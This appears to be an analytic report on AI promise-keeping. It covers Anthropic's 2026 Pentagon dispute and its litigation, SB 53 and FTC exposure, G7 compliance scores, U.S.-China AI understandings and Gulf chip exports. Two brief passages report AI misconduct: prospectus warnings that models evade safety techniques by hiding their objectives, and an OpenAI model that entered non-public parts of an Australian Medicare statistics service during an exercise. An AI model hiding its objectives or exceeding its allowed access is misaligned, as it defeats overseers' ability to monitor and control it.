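Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon ruled out using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told officials that AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept that term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

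On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's tools at once, Fortune (2026) reported. Hegseth called the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and announced that no military contractor could do business with it. A formal order in March gave the Pentagon's offices up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and its executives described the damage in sworn statements. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales* includes a list that Reuters compiled from the court papers.

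| Business affected | Amount | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | Over $150 million a year | Immediate loss expected |
| All public-sector work | Over $500 million a year | Could shrink or disappear if defence contractors left |
| A partner's project for the Food and Drug Administration | Over $100 million in expected revenue | Partner had switched to a rival model |
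| Negotiations with financial institutions | About $180 million combined | Disrupted |
| One further contract | $15 million | Paused |
| A financial technology customer | $10 million | Customer had cut it to $5 million |
| Anthropic's whole business in 2026 | "Multiple billions" | Forecast |

More than 100 business customers had also contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it. Anthropic gave these figures while trying to convince a judge that it faced irreparable harm, so it had reason to estimate high. The four private-sector and Food and Drug Administration setbacks that had already occurred by March total about $300 million, less than 2% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter alone, and some of the disrupted negotiations may have succeeded later.

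The forecast of billions can't be checked in the same way, because nobody knows what Anthropic would have earned without the dispute. The company returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, but its costs had jumped, and Nolan's account of the results contains no evidence that the dispute with the Pentagon caused the loss.

These customers feared the consequences of dealing with Anthropic and were not punishing a broken promise. The financial technology company said the "situation" with the Pentagon had made it unwilling to commit to more spending. It reacted much as a bank does when dealing with a country on the FATF grey list. A business can have this fear without sharing the government's opinion of the supplier. The losses therefore came mostly from linkage, since the government had made other companies' military work depend on avoiding Anthropic.

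According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that the dispute could still cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits ended. It said customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Companies usually face this kind of distrust after breaking a promise, but Anthropic warned of it after refusing to give up a limit.

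### What it gained

On 28 February, the day after the government's orders, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store, ahead of ChatGPT, according to LightSource. Some people may have downloaded it to reward the company for its stand, while others had probably just heard its name on the news for the first time. A free download also brings in no money by itself.

Support also came from inside the industry. S&P Global reported that dozens of researchers and engineers at OpenAI and DeepMind filed a brief in a personal capacity, warning that the government had set a dangerous precedent. Because they worked for Anthropic's competitors and had nothing obvious to gain, their brief is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's stand improved its reputation among people it might want to hire. Microsoft also filed a brief, but that is weaker evidence because it had built Anthropic's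 products into services for the Pentagon and faced costs of its own.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, also gained, reaching its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the orders (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Other developers could see that a company that held to its limits might lose a customer to one quicker to agree.

### What the courts decided

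The government had used two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally under the narrower law. She found that officials had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, and had no real basis for believing it would sabotage its own model. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported that her order permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures in that case.

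On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That act covers the risk that somebody will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that good intentions made no difference because the definition depended on Anthropic's actions, not its motives. Anthropic said it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version's behaviour through training, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever.

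The majority also rejected the free-speech argument that had succeeded in California. In its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for the company's opinions about AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law to cover deception and sabotage, not a supplier that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

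On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company argued in its petition that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had not given the advance notice the law required. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Samuel Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed decisions favouring the executive. For now, one designation is void and the other remains in effect.

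The case shows that a developer can have different reputations with different groups. People worried about surveillance took Anthropic's conduct as evidence that it would keep a limit even when doing so was expensive, while to the Pentagon it suggested that the company might one day withhold software that soldiers needed. Emil Michael, a senior official, cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Anthropic described the episode as a misunderstanding. A use limit is more believable when the developer can enforce it, but that ability worried the Pentagon.

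In the compliance formula, a government's threats count toward g, the gain from breaking a promise. Anthropic could have avoided the dispute by giving way. It refused even though g was large, which is stronger evidence about its reliability than a dozen safety reports published on time. But this evidence concerns only one kind of promise, and Anthropic dropped another, its promise to pause, that same week.

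### California's law against ignoring one's own rules

A company's voluntary promise can later acquire legal weight. SB 53, the California law that The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating, does this directly by requiring the largest developers to follow their own frameworks.

SB 53 treats rewriting a framework more leniently than breaching it. A developer that materially changes its framework need only publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them, unless the developer spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds. Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty.

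SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny for a leading developer. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic took in that much every eight minutes. If the law deters companies at all, it probably does so through the official finding that would accompany a fine. Customers would learn from it whether OpenAI or its critics had read the framework correctly. Foreign investors, similarly, reacted more strongly once a tribunal had ruled against a government.

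### Deception and the Federal Trade Commission

Consumer protection law covers many more promises than SB 53 does. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it nationally, can act against deceptive practices without an AI-specific statute. The FTC has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. Companies also need a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them.

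Facebook voluntarily told users that they could keep information private, then allowed others to see it. In 2012, it settled the FTC's charges by accepting a binding privacy order. In 2019, after the FTC found that it had broken the order, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026, one day after the White House signing, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Brinsa notes that the inquiry began in the summer, before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so it was not a response to that incident. In October, CBS News reported that the agency had demanded documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly including some on safety incidents and safeguards (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding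 Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

An investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law, and the FTC has not said which statements it is examining. It may also use its separate power over unfair practices. For that, it has to show that a practice does consumers substantial harm, that they have no reasonable way to escape it, and that the harm is greater than any good the practice does for buyers or for competition. General anxiety about advanced AI would not be enough. The 53 leaked images are a better basis for a case than a broken promise to publish a framework, because the leak affected identifiable consumers.

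The harder problem for the FTC is showing that a safety promise matters to a consumer's decision. Few people subscribing to a chatbot have read the Seoul commitments. A business that bought coding agents because the seller called them "isolated" has a much better complaint. Deception law therefore protects the people whose distrust already costs companies the most, and does least for people who don't do business with those companies.

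### State attorneys general and investors

States also have their own consumer laws. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI replied that it had built industry-leading protections. These suits are about harm to users, but they depend on what the company told people about safety.

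State officials can also use charity law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity. No customer could have enforced that mission, but it gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware bargaining power when OpenAI needed them not to oppose its conversion to a more ordinary corporate structure in October 2025. In exchange, OpenAI accepted conditions that included a safety committee, under the nonprofit, with the power to stop a model's release.

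Selling shares to the public creates another legal risk. American law holds a company responsible for material falsehoods in documents such as Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November. Investors who buy shares under it do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. This encourages companies to be frank about danger. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in the original filing of roughly 300. They include warnings that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives, and that the company may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

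Those warnings make it hard for investors to claim that Anthropic misled them about a danger described in the prospectus. If Guzman is right that observers revise their opinions only when something surprises them, the warnings may also reduce the damage to Anthropic's reputation from failures it predicted.

### Why vague praise is safe

American courts call exaggerated or general praise "puffery", and usually refuse to treat it as deception because no reasonable person would rely on it. They have also applied this idea to companies' statements about their own ethics. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive Mark Hurd resigned in 2010 for breaking the company's code of conduct, shareholders sued, arguing that the company had misled them by promoting the code. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2017. It reasoned that a code of ethics states aspirations, which can't be proven false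 the way a sales figure can. That court's rulings bind federal judges in California, where most of the large AI developers are based.

The table shows how the distinction might apply to AI. The statements are invented.

| Statement | Could it support a claim of deception? |
|---|---|
| "We take safety extremely seriously" | Almost certainly not |
| "We aim to test our models responsibly" | Probably not |
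| "We will pause training if our safeguards fall behind" | Mainly if the company never meant to do so, or kept advertising the promise after abandoning it |
| "Outside experts tested this model before release" | Yes, if they had not |
| "Our agents cannot reach the internet during testing" | Yes, if buyers relied on it and it was false |

Statements about the present carry the most legal risk because evidence can immediately contradict them. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, since the company may have meant it sincerely and later changed its mind. A developer that expects to break such a promise can reduce its legal risk by openly withdrawing it first, because deception law, like SB 53, penalises concealment more reliably than a change of mind.

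### Do legal risks make companies promise less?

Developers now seem to keep their legal duties separate from their broader ambitions. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework for regulators and an older Preparedness Framework for decisions about its models. Anthropic lists its Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on its transparency page. If SB 53 applies only to the compliance document, a company can put modest duties there and keep its stronger language in a policy that no official enforces.

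Anthropic has also restructured its scaling policy. Version 3.0, which took effect less than two months after SB 53 did, begins with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a roadmap and rules for risk reports, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the same structure. A company cannot breach a recommendation it makes to others, and a report describes what the company has found more than it restricts what the company may do next.

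The timing proves little about the cause. Anthropic said it removed its pause promise because of competition and did not mention legal risk, and OpenAI added its clause about rivals in April 2025, before SB 53 became law. A company may also keep two documents simply because regulators ask for particular topics in a particular form. The law requires the largest developers to have a framework and specifies what it must cover, so they cannot avoid making promises altogether.

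Legal risk probably affects which promises developers make more than how many they make. Developers have good reason to publish procedures that their lawyers are confident they can follow, and to avoid a promise to stop, which could unpredictably become very expensive to keep. The procedures will be more believable now that breaking them can bring a state investigation. A promise to stop would do more for people outside the company, but hardly any of them can penalize a developer for withdrawing it.

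## Have governments kept their AI promises, and who checks?

Nonprofits, regulators and courts all check whether AI companies keep their promises, but far fewer people check governments. The longest-running public record comes from the G7 Research Group, a network of scholars, students and professionals based at the University of Toronto, which has reported every year since 1996 on whether governments kept their G7 summit promises.

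### How the G7 scores work

G7 leaders made 148 commitments at their June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) scores the seven countries and the EU on 20 of them, chosen to reflect the breadth and focus of the summit's agenda. Volunteers searched public documents and news reports for actions each government took over the following year. A government scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for inaction or action against the commitment. The report also gives the scores as percentages, with partial compliance counting as 50%.

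Only two of the 20 commitments were mainly about AI. G7 members promised to sustain investment in programmes that help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI, and to adopt AI to help build secure, resilient and affordable energy systems and supply chains. Average compliance with each was 88%.

| G7 member | AI for smaller businesses | AI for energy | All 20 commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Full | Full | 95% |
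| Canada | Full | Full | 93% |
| United Kingdom | Full | Partial | 90% |
| Germany | Full | Full | 78% |
| Italy | Full | Full | 78% |
| France | Full | Full | 73% |
| United States | Partial | Full | 73% |
| Japan | Partial | Partial | 65% |

Both promises are about using AI more, so a government could score well on them without doing anything about AI's dangers. This partly reflects what the leaders discussed. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, noted that the governance of leading AI models was mostly absent from the summit. The leaders still made 70 commitments on digital technology, just over 67% of them on AI, according to Scott in *G7 France*, a volume prepared for the next summit. That leaves about 45 AI commitments that nobody scored.

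### How lenient are the scores?

Of the 160 scores the eight members received across the 20 commitments, 106 were for full compliance, 45 for partial compliance and 9 for failure. If partial compliance counted as zero, the overall average would fall from 80% to 66%, and the average for each AI commitment would fall from 88% to 75%.

The wording of the promises also makes it easier for governments to score well. Neither AI commitment contains an amount or a date, so a government could get full marks for a modest programme it was already planning. The scores don't measure what a government would have done without the promise, which is the same selection problem that complicates research on treaties. The lowest average score, 31%, was for a promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals. This was one of the few commitments to name a specific output, so analysts could more easily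 see that it was missing. This is only one case, but it is consistent with the argument that it's harder to tell when a vague promise has been broken.

The table compares recent summits. The digital figures include AI. The 2025 figure is the average for the six digital commitments in the final report, and the two earlier figures come from *G7 France*.

| Summit | All assessed commitments | Digital commitments | United States, all assessed commitments |
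|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 2023 | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| Apulia, 2024 | 92% | 94% | 75% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | 80% | 91% | 73% |

The G7 Research Group assesses different commitments each year, so small differences between summits mean little. But the American score dropped too far to dismiss, and much of the drop happened within a single set of commitments. At the interim assessment, around the end of 2024, the group gave the United States 95% for that year's promises. By the final assessment, after Donald Trump had returned to office, the score had fallen to 75%, while the scores of six other members had risen.

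### Reports from companies, not governments

Under the G7's own scheme for monitoring AI, the reporting framework of the Hiroshima process, organisations answer 39 questions on topics such as how they identify risks, protect their systems and label AI-generated content. The framework does not record whether governments keep their promises. Bogen and colleagues counted nine reports from Japanese organisations, seven from American ones, and two each from Canada and Germany. None came from Britain, France or Italy, although their governments helped to create the scheme.

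The reports are hard to compare even as a record of companies' conduct. They range from 9 to 60 pages, and each organisation decides whether to describe particular models, company-wide practices or both. Bogen and colleagues also mention research at the University of Tokyo in which participants objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports.

The governments kept their Trento promise to develop a way to monitor companies, if collecting voluntary reports counts as monitoring. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* describes the scheme as useful for gathering information but not for holding anyone accountable, and suggests that the G7 press governments to make reporting compulsory. If governments promised this, outsiders could easily check whether each had passed the necessary law.

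### What became of the summit promises

Nobody publishes regular scores for the promises that governments made at the AI summits, so outsiders have to check them one at a time. The Bletchley promise to build a shared scientific understanding of AI risks produced the first full International AI Safety Report, which an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit.

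In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work on common thresholds for severe AI risks in time for the summit in France. The declaration from that summit, held in Paris, contained no such thresholds. But the ministers had promised only to work on them, so a government that lost interest could still deny breaking its promise.

### Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons

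The promises between the United States and China are the hardest to check, because they concern military secrets and neither side has published a detailed text. The earliest dates from 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru. According to the White House, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary included the same point.

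The promise required little new from the United States. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy review had already committed the country to keeping a human involved in such decisions, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. Observers therefore learned more about China, which had not publicly matched the American position.

To keep the promise, each government must ensure that a person makes any decision to launch nuclear weapons. Outsiders would struggle to discover a breach before it was too late. In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union began operating Perimeter, a partly automated system for ordering a nuclear strike if an attack had killed the country's leaders. The Western public learned of it only in the 1990s. Perimeter reportedly left the last step to a few officers in a bunker, so even experts who knew how it worked could disagree about whether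 it kept humans in control. They could disagree in the same way about a system in which AI analysed the warning data and recommended a launch to a president who had only minutes to decide.

### A channel for AI incidents

In Manhattan on 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. Within a week, the two governments had agreed to set up the alert channel and hold a regular dialogue.

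The Chinese and American accounts differ in wording and detail. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes a dialogue on AI and a channel for "AI-related incidents". The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), said that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Chinese statements kept using "artificial intelligence". The difference is harmless if "super intelligence" is only a new name for AI, but if American officials apply it only to the most advanced models, the two governments may disagree about which incidents they promised to report.

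The agenda for the U.S.-China AI talks is also unclear. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent expected them to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over consequential decisions, but neither appeared in China's public summary. Neither government has said who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after a warning.

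Chinese negotiators apparently saw the same gaps. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited someone involved in the talks as saying that time had been short and that the two countries would move on to specific issues in November. The post, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, argued that the channel must not remain a verbal promise. It said the two sides needed to agree on what counts as a serious risk, which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what would happen if one side failed to report.

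Without such rules, even a well-documented incident may not show whether a government kept its word. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026. The agreement came later, but if an American model did the same thing today, nobody outside the US and Chinese governments could say whether Washington would have to warn Beijing about an incident with an Australian victim.

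Only the two governments would normally know whether a warning had been sent. If one failed to warn the other, the other could detect this only by learning of the incident another way. This is probably easier for Beijing, since American developers have publicly disclosed several incidents, while most Chinese developers publish little even about their safety tests.

### Did the November dialogue take place?

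It is unclear whether the United States and China have kept their promises to hold an AI dialogue and set up an incident channel. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports that on 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson declined to say when the dialogue would meet or whether senior officials would attend. In a November speech reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Bessent said that work had begun with the creation of the dialogue, but that the countries were still establishing the incident channel. By 17 November the two countries had announced no date for the talks. A week later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the dialogue as due that month.

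No public confirmation has surfaced that the session took place. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November as the session. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that officials had already held a first AI dialogue during trade talks in September, which explains why Xinhua called the November session the "next round".

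If the November session did not happen, the governments missed a deadline they had announced. But either side could have prevented the meeting, so its absence does not show which was responsible. The delay could damage the reputation of both, or of neither if each persuades its own allies that the other was to blame.

### Who agreed to what on military AI?

The understanding of November 2026 rests almost entirely on Bessent's television interview. According to AsiaOne, he described it in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and no major operation should begin without a human involved.

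These versions would permit very different conduct. Suppose a general approves an attack and then releases a thousand drones that choose their own targets. The general has kept the last version of the promise, because a human was involved in launching the operation. The first version would also require a human to have some part in the drones' decisions about whom to strike.

The Chinese account contains no agreement on military AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This statement is general and does not mention weapons or armed forces. Xi may have agreed to more in private, but if China later used autonomous weapons in a major attack, it could say it had never publicly promised not to.

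| Understanding | American account | Chinese account | What keeping it would involve | Who could tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use them | The same | A person decides on any launch | Almost nobody before a launch |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Prompt warnings of serious incidents | A channel for AI-related incidents | A working contact point and timely warnings | The other government, if it learns of an incident in another way |
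| AI dialogue, September 2026 | To meet by November | Next round in November | A meeting | Anyone, if either government announces it |
| Military AI, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, or at least in major operations | AI should always remain under human control | Depends on the version | Mainly each side's own armed forces |

### Declining to sign

A government that refuses to sign an AI declaration has not broken a promise, though critics sometimes describe it that way. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

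Neither government breached the declaration, because neither had accepted it. Their refusal to sign also did not contradict the Bletchley Declaration, which both had signed in 2023, because that text did not oblige them to accept later ones. Britain continued to fund one of the largest government institutes for testing advanced AI.

At the military AI summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the declaration, which included principles on human responsibility for AI weapons. The United States and China did not endorse it. The United States had endorsed the less detailed Blueprint for Action at the previous summit in 2024, but it did not break that commitment by declining to endorse the new declaration.

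Other governments can still learn something from a refusal about what a country is willing to promise. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2026 that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Other governments may reasonably expect fewer American signatures, but they have no new reason to doubt the promises Washington makes. A government that signs only what it means to carry out could earn a better reputation for compliance than one that signs everything. If refusing to sign hurt a government's reputation as much as breaking a promise, governments would have more reason to sign declarations they intended to ignore.

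### When a new government changes course

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. This did not breach the Bletchley or Seoul declarations, since neither obliged the United States to keep the order. It also fulfilled the 2024 Republican platform's pledge to American voters to repeal the order. Foreign governments had months of warning, so by Guzman's reasoning about surprise, they should have learned little about American reliability from the decision.

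The G7 scores are better evidence of what happens to promises that a new government inherits. Biden had joined the 2024 commitments, but the Research Group scores countries, so the fall from 95% to 75% counts against the United States. Another government might reasonably blame Trump instead, and we can't tell from the scores who is responsible. The scores also cover all kinds of promises, most of them unrelated to AI.

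One reversal is usually better evidence about a leader than about a state, but repeated reversals can be evidence about the state. Suppose that each US presidential election has an even chance of bringing the other party to power, and that a new party drops its predecessor's AI promises half the time. A promise would then have a 75% chance of surviving one election and a 56% chance of surviving two, even if every president kept their own promises. Foreign governments could trust each president personally and still doubt any American promise meant to last ten years, because the risk comes from changes of government.

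The promise on nuclear weapons that Biden made in Lima may have survived the change of president. A nuclear strike is a major military action, so Trump's understanding with Xi, as Bessent described it, would cover that promise. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the promise in a joint text.

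## Does a government's record on AI affect its access to chips, research and security cooperation?

Most governments value advanced chips, research partners and military help far more than a good score for keeping AI promises. If a poor record on AI put those benefits at risk, a government would have reason to keep even a promise that nobody can enforce. The effect of a government's record is hard to isolate because the governments with the best access are mostly rich, allied with the United States, or both. The most informative cases are therefore those where a government's record changed while its wealth and alliances did not, or its access changed while its record did not.

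### How G42 got its first advanced chips

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a rich American partner that also trades heavily with China. It needs American chips for its AI plans, and it has largely entrusted those plans to one company, G42, chaired by its national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan.

According to a Financial Times report relayed in Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, American intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that technology from the Emirati company G42 had reached the Chinese company Huawei and helped extend the range of China's air-to-air missiles. G42 may not have known about the military use, and the UAE may not have broken any law. The episode therefore gave Washington reason to worry that G42 was too close to China, but not necessarily that it broke promises. ECFR's *Trump's AI thaw* reports that in late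 2023 the Biden administration effectively barred Nvidia's best chips from the UAE and Saudi Arabia, fearing that they could end up in China.

G42 responded by cutting its Chinese ties. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on its researchers' visit to the UAE in late 2024. G42 told them that it had sold its stakes in ByteDance and two other Chinese technology companies in November 2023, and had scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion worth of Chinese hardware. A G42 representative admitted that much of the hardware had already lost a good deal of its value. Microsoft officials said their own staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment.

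These changes helped prepare the way for Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024. The Jerusalem Post reports that the deal included a binding security framework, which the companies developed in consultation with both governments. According to CSIS, the deal reportedly forbids G42 to use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and requires Microsoft's permission before G42 shares the technology with other governments or armed forces. Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024) reported that the US government had cleared the first advanced chips for the partnership by December 2024.

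G42's case is the best evidence that conduct affected access. American officials told the Emiratis what they wanted, and changed their minds after G42 had done much of it. Wealth and alliance don't explain the change, because the UAE was about as rich and as friendly to Washington in 2023 as in 2024. Lim (2024), in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*, reported that the White House welcomed the investment because it pushed Huawei out. This was linkage in the sense used earlier, because Washington deliberately made access to chips depend on G42's choice of suppliers.

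It is less clear that Washington came to trust G42's word. The chips went to a site that Microsoft operates, so American officials could rely on an American company. Bloomberg had reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese investments had moved to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees. G42 had technically done what it said, but CSIS considers the transfer more of a reorganisation than a divestment. Its researchers found it odd that China, which has retaliated against other countries for removing its equipment, did not complain publicly. They suggest the Emirati and Chinese governments may have had a quiet understanding.

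Some Emirati officials complained to the researchers that the United States had rewarded their country too little, keeping it in the same export category as Pakistan and Yemen despite years of cooperation on space and nuclear power. One said the government was hesitant to cut further ties with China until Washington explained how a country could move to a better category. A G42 executive said the cost of the security controls was driving customers to less careful competitors. A government has less reason to build a record of good conduct if the burdens are immediate and the reward is delayed and uncertain.

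### How money changed the quantity

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world. A country in the same group as the UAE could have bought roughly 50,000 advanced chips by 2027, or about twice as many if its government agreed on security arrangements with Washington. Companies could have qualified for more by meeting detailed security standards. The rule would have linked chip access to security assurances more systematically than any earlier policy. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*.

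Trump announced a much larger arrangement with the UAE that same month. According to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025), the United States planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. G42's share alone, up to 100,000 chips a year, was twice what the whole UAE could ordinarily have bought in about three years under Biden's rule. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* reported that the plan worried policymakers and analysts in Washington, partly because of the Gulf states' ambivalent ties to the United States.

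G42's record cannot explain such a large increase, because it is not known to have improved much between January and May. The American president and the money on offer had changed. The UAE had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and under the accord it would match the value of its chip shipments with investments there.

The UAE's chips arrived slowly, again partly because of money. investingLive's *Nvidia’s U.A.E. chip deal stalls over U.S. investment demands and China concerns* (2025), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made export approvals depend on the promised investments. Concern about the UAE's links with China added to the delay. The Star reported in October 2025 that the first permits included no chips for G42 and that further permits would depend partly on the UAE's investment plans.

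A government's performance therefore affected its access in 2025, but much of that performance was financial. A promise to invest in American companies is valuable to the officials who approve chip exports, and it is easier to check than a promise to guard the chips. CSIS points out that people can use AI chips remotely, so a Chinese company could benefit from a data centre in Abu Dhabi even if no chips left the building.

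Microsoft's experience is better evidence that security affected licensing decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that the company received licences in September 2025 to ship more than 60,000 Nvidia chips to the UAE under "stringent" safeguards. According to Middle East Eye, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had won earlier licences from the Biden administration "in no small measure" because of its work to meet security conditions. Smith was praising his own company, but if he was right, the record that helped win those licences was Microsoft's rather than the UAE's.

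In November 2025, G42 received permission to buy chips directly. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, or the equivalent. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the department said it would monitor their compliance.

Washington treated the two companies equally, even though G42 had spent two years removing Chinese equipment and accepting audits, while Humain was about six months old and had almost no record. If Washington had been rewarding past conduct, G42 should have received more chips or easier conditions. Both companies belonged to rich partner states that had promised large investments. That is a simpler explanation for the equal treatment than G42's worse past, which officials might cite.

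Each company still has something to lose if it violates the conditions. G42 would need more permits to reach its planned 100,000 chips a year, so a violation could mean losing access to tens of thousands of chips. Outsiders cannot judge how serious this risk is without knowing what the companies agreed to. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) discusses publicising the requirements as part of a clear roadmap for Gulf exports. Other governments could then see what they must do to obtain chips, which is what the Emirati officials had asked for.

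Even a government that Washington accused of stealing technology could buy some chips. In August 2025, Trump loosened restrictions on sales of less advanced AI chips to China, provided that the chipmakers gave the American government a share of the revenue. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, said the decision suggested to Gulf states that American export policy had become more transactional.

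### The reward after the war with Iran

On 10 July 2026, the UAE got the better export category its officials had wanted. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), Emirati government agencies, G42 and its cloud company Core42 can now receive advanced AI chips without a licence. So can eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and their subsidiaries in the UAE.

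The Commerce Department gave several reasons. It praised the UAE's export controls and said that American officials stationed there worked closely with Emirati authorities to stop smuggling. It also cited the two countries' defence partnership, the UAE's help in a recent American operation against Iran, and Emirati investments in the United States worth over $1 trillion.

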